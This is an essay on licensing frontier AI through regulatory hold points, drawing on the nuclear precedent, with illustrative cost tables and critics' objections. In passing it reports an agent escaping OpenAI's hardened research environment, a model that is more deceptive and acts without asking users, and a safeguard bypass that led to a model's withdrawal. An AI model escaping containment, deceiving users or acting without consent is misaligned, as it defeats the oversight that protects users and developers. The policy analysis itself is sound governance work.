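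Training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities once reinforcement learning starts, because a model can gain skills from relatively little of it. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Pachocki wants common limits based partly on perplexity, which developers would not cross until their ability to monitor models reached a concrete milestone. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its perplexity scores with internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. An outside assessor should be able to run the test that triggers a hold point.

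### Who should hold the gate

In September OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that each be able to veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The proposal would also make safety part of the performance reviews of the managers in charge of training. Individual vetoes help because a single manager with doubts can stop a run. However, everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI and know how a delay would hurt it.

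The scheme therefore gives the regulator the decisions that are hardest to reverse or that expose outsiders to a new danger. Evaluators with desks inside the company could advise the regulator because, according to Amodei, they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could develop the tests, but the regulator would have to decide whether they were good enough, because the companies would be writing standards for themselves.

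### Trying the scheme on 2026

The hold point before tool access is the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since assessors would have tried to break out of the environment before OpenAI put its agents there. It might still have been released too early, because escape tests can reveal gaps but cannot prove that none remain. OpenAI had hardened its research environments and attacked them in tests during August, yet an agent found another way out in September.

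OpenAI's own release check worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back after poor results in internal tests. The scheme would have given that decision a regulator's backing but probably would not have changed it.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that even a sound release gate must be backed by a power to act after release. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off the released model, apparently because of a newly reported way around its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. A permission gate therefore needs published criteria for withdrawing a model as well as for releasing one.

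### What a hold costs

The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named. A developer pays $10 million a day for a cluster of chips and plans a 90-day run costing $900 million. A regulator keeps one gate shut for two weeks.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cluster for 14 days | $140 million |
| Value recovered by giving 60 per cent of the capacity to other work, at three-quarters of its normal worth | $63 million |
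| Net cost of the hold | $77 million |
| Net cost if assessors work alongside the training and the hold lasts three days | $16.5 million |

The two-week hold adds about 9 per cent to the cost of the run. It also costs more than a similar wait at a nuclear plant, where a 15-day delay costs about £29 million in interest on £10 billion already spent. Leaving chips idle is expensive because they become outdated much faster than reactors, so even more of the review for an AI gate needs to happen before the developer is ready to continue.

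Losing customers during a hold could cost more than the cluster time. If the new model would earn an extra $15 million a day until rivals caught up, a two-week hold could cost another $210 million. Most of that loss would disappear if competitors faced the same hold, which is the best commercial argument for a common rule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a delay to its own training, WPXI reports, though other news may have contributed.

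Whether the hold is worth $77 million depends on the harm it might prevent. For an incident that would cause $1 billion of damage, the hold would have to cut the probability by 7.7 percentage points, a large reduction to expect from a two-week hold. For one that would cause $100 billion, less than a tenth of a point would be enough. In September Amodei warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. Anyone who finds that plausible will think the hold is worth the money, while someone who expects only more incidents like those of 2026 will prefer shorter holds and better monitoring.

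Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its system adds 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that computing costs $4 million a day in the example, monitoring adds $800,000 a day, or $72 million over the run, which is nearly as much as the two-week hold.

### Where the nuclear precedent breaks

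*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that researchers who draw on nuclear safety for domestic AI regulation tend to be optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. One idea they borrow is "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to show that risks stay below limits set in advance. But AI differs from nuclear power in ways that call for changes to those frameworks.

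Because AI has no settled safety standard, its training and release need more hold points, each permitting less. A safety argument too weak to justify a whole training run may be enough to justify the next ten days of it. A reactor's safety case can cover decades because engineers know how steel and water behave. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that nuclear or aviation rigour is hard to match, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which is about using AI in nuclear plants, found few attempts to write safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two it cited concerned hypothetical systems.

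One checkpoint's test results may also fail to predict how the next will behave, so developers need to repeat tests even on similar models. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user. ONR could relax its checks on the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C because the lifting work was nearly the same as for the first. An AI regulator could likewise relax its checks on the security of a data centre it had already inspected, but not on a new model's behaviour.

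Frequent changes to AI systems call for lighter hold points. A company may update a model every few weeks and connect it to new software between updates. A safety case covers a system in a given context, as Feakins and colleagues point out, so new tools can invalidate it even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's published commitments already require it to revise its safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A full review of every change would overwhelm developers and regulators. The offshore test for a material change would work better. The developer would compare each version with the one the regulator accepted, so small changes could not add up unnoticed.

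Publishing a model's weights needs its own hold point, because a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers but can't recall weights that others have copied. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, the release of weights and access through a company's servers as three separate things to license, and concludes that such licensing would be constitutional in the United States. Publishing the weights should face the strictest test of the three, because it is permanent. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, and theft can happen at any time after training starts, so the regulator has to assess security before the run.

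Competition from foreign developers mostly requires tools other than gates. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each of the six gates held a model for two weeks, the total delay would be 12 weeks, or nearly half of a six-month lead. Three-day holds would reduce the total to 18 days, but no gate can make a foreign company wait. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Xi Jinping described Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". Export controls might preserve the lead and an agreement with China might make it matter less, but the two policies could interfere with each other.

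The shortage of qualified assessors is a reason to give the regulator only a few of the gates. Suppose five companies each develop four large models a year, and each gate decision takes six assessors three weeks. Six gates per model would require 120 decisions a year and about 47 full-time assessors. If the regulator kept only three gates, it would need half as many, not counting the work on decisions it calls in from other gates. These numbers are also invented, but METR's team inside Anthropic has only six people, and AI companies compete to hire the same experts.

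Any gate is too slow to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. OpenAI has built a control that can halt its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports. OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It has also proposed that training stop automatically when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The regulator should require working versions of all three measures before a developer gives a model tools.

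### The sceptics' case

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear power altogether. *AI Behind Closed Doors* left reactors and aircraft out of its main case studies because accidents with them are usually more localised. It chose biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which, like AI, can spread widely and quickly and are hard to clean up. This is a good argument for learning from those industries too. It also supports early gates, since harm that spreads further is a stronger reason to ask permission first.

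Others object to giving officials control of the hold points. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would be a single point of failure. Events in June gave this objection some force. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the order against Fable 5 came from safety concerns or from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government's framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear which models it covered. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but a government determined to punish a company could still delay its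 releases.

The third complaint is that a gate would test paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that companies already run tests before release, but that the results aren't binding. Nuclear regulation has the same weakness, and regulators deal with it partly by inspecting the site and reading the company's fault logs. The equivalent for AI would be access to complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing these so that nobody can alter them. An assessor with the time and skill to search these records could check a developer's account of an incident.

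Critics also point out that rivals are not slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is a better argument against voluntary pauses than against a law, which would bind Google too. Amodei concedes that some forms of cooperation on pace are legally difficult without government support, so companies may struggle to coordinate until there is a law.

The opposite criticism is that hold points would make a reckless project look respectable. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. A hold point improves on Amodei's assurance only if the regulator can withhold permission for years when evidence of safety is missing. For the most capable models, this could amount to the pause that Amodei rejects. Companies that want licensing without a pause would have to say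 who could overrule the regulator, and on what grounds.
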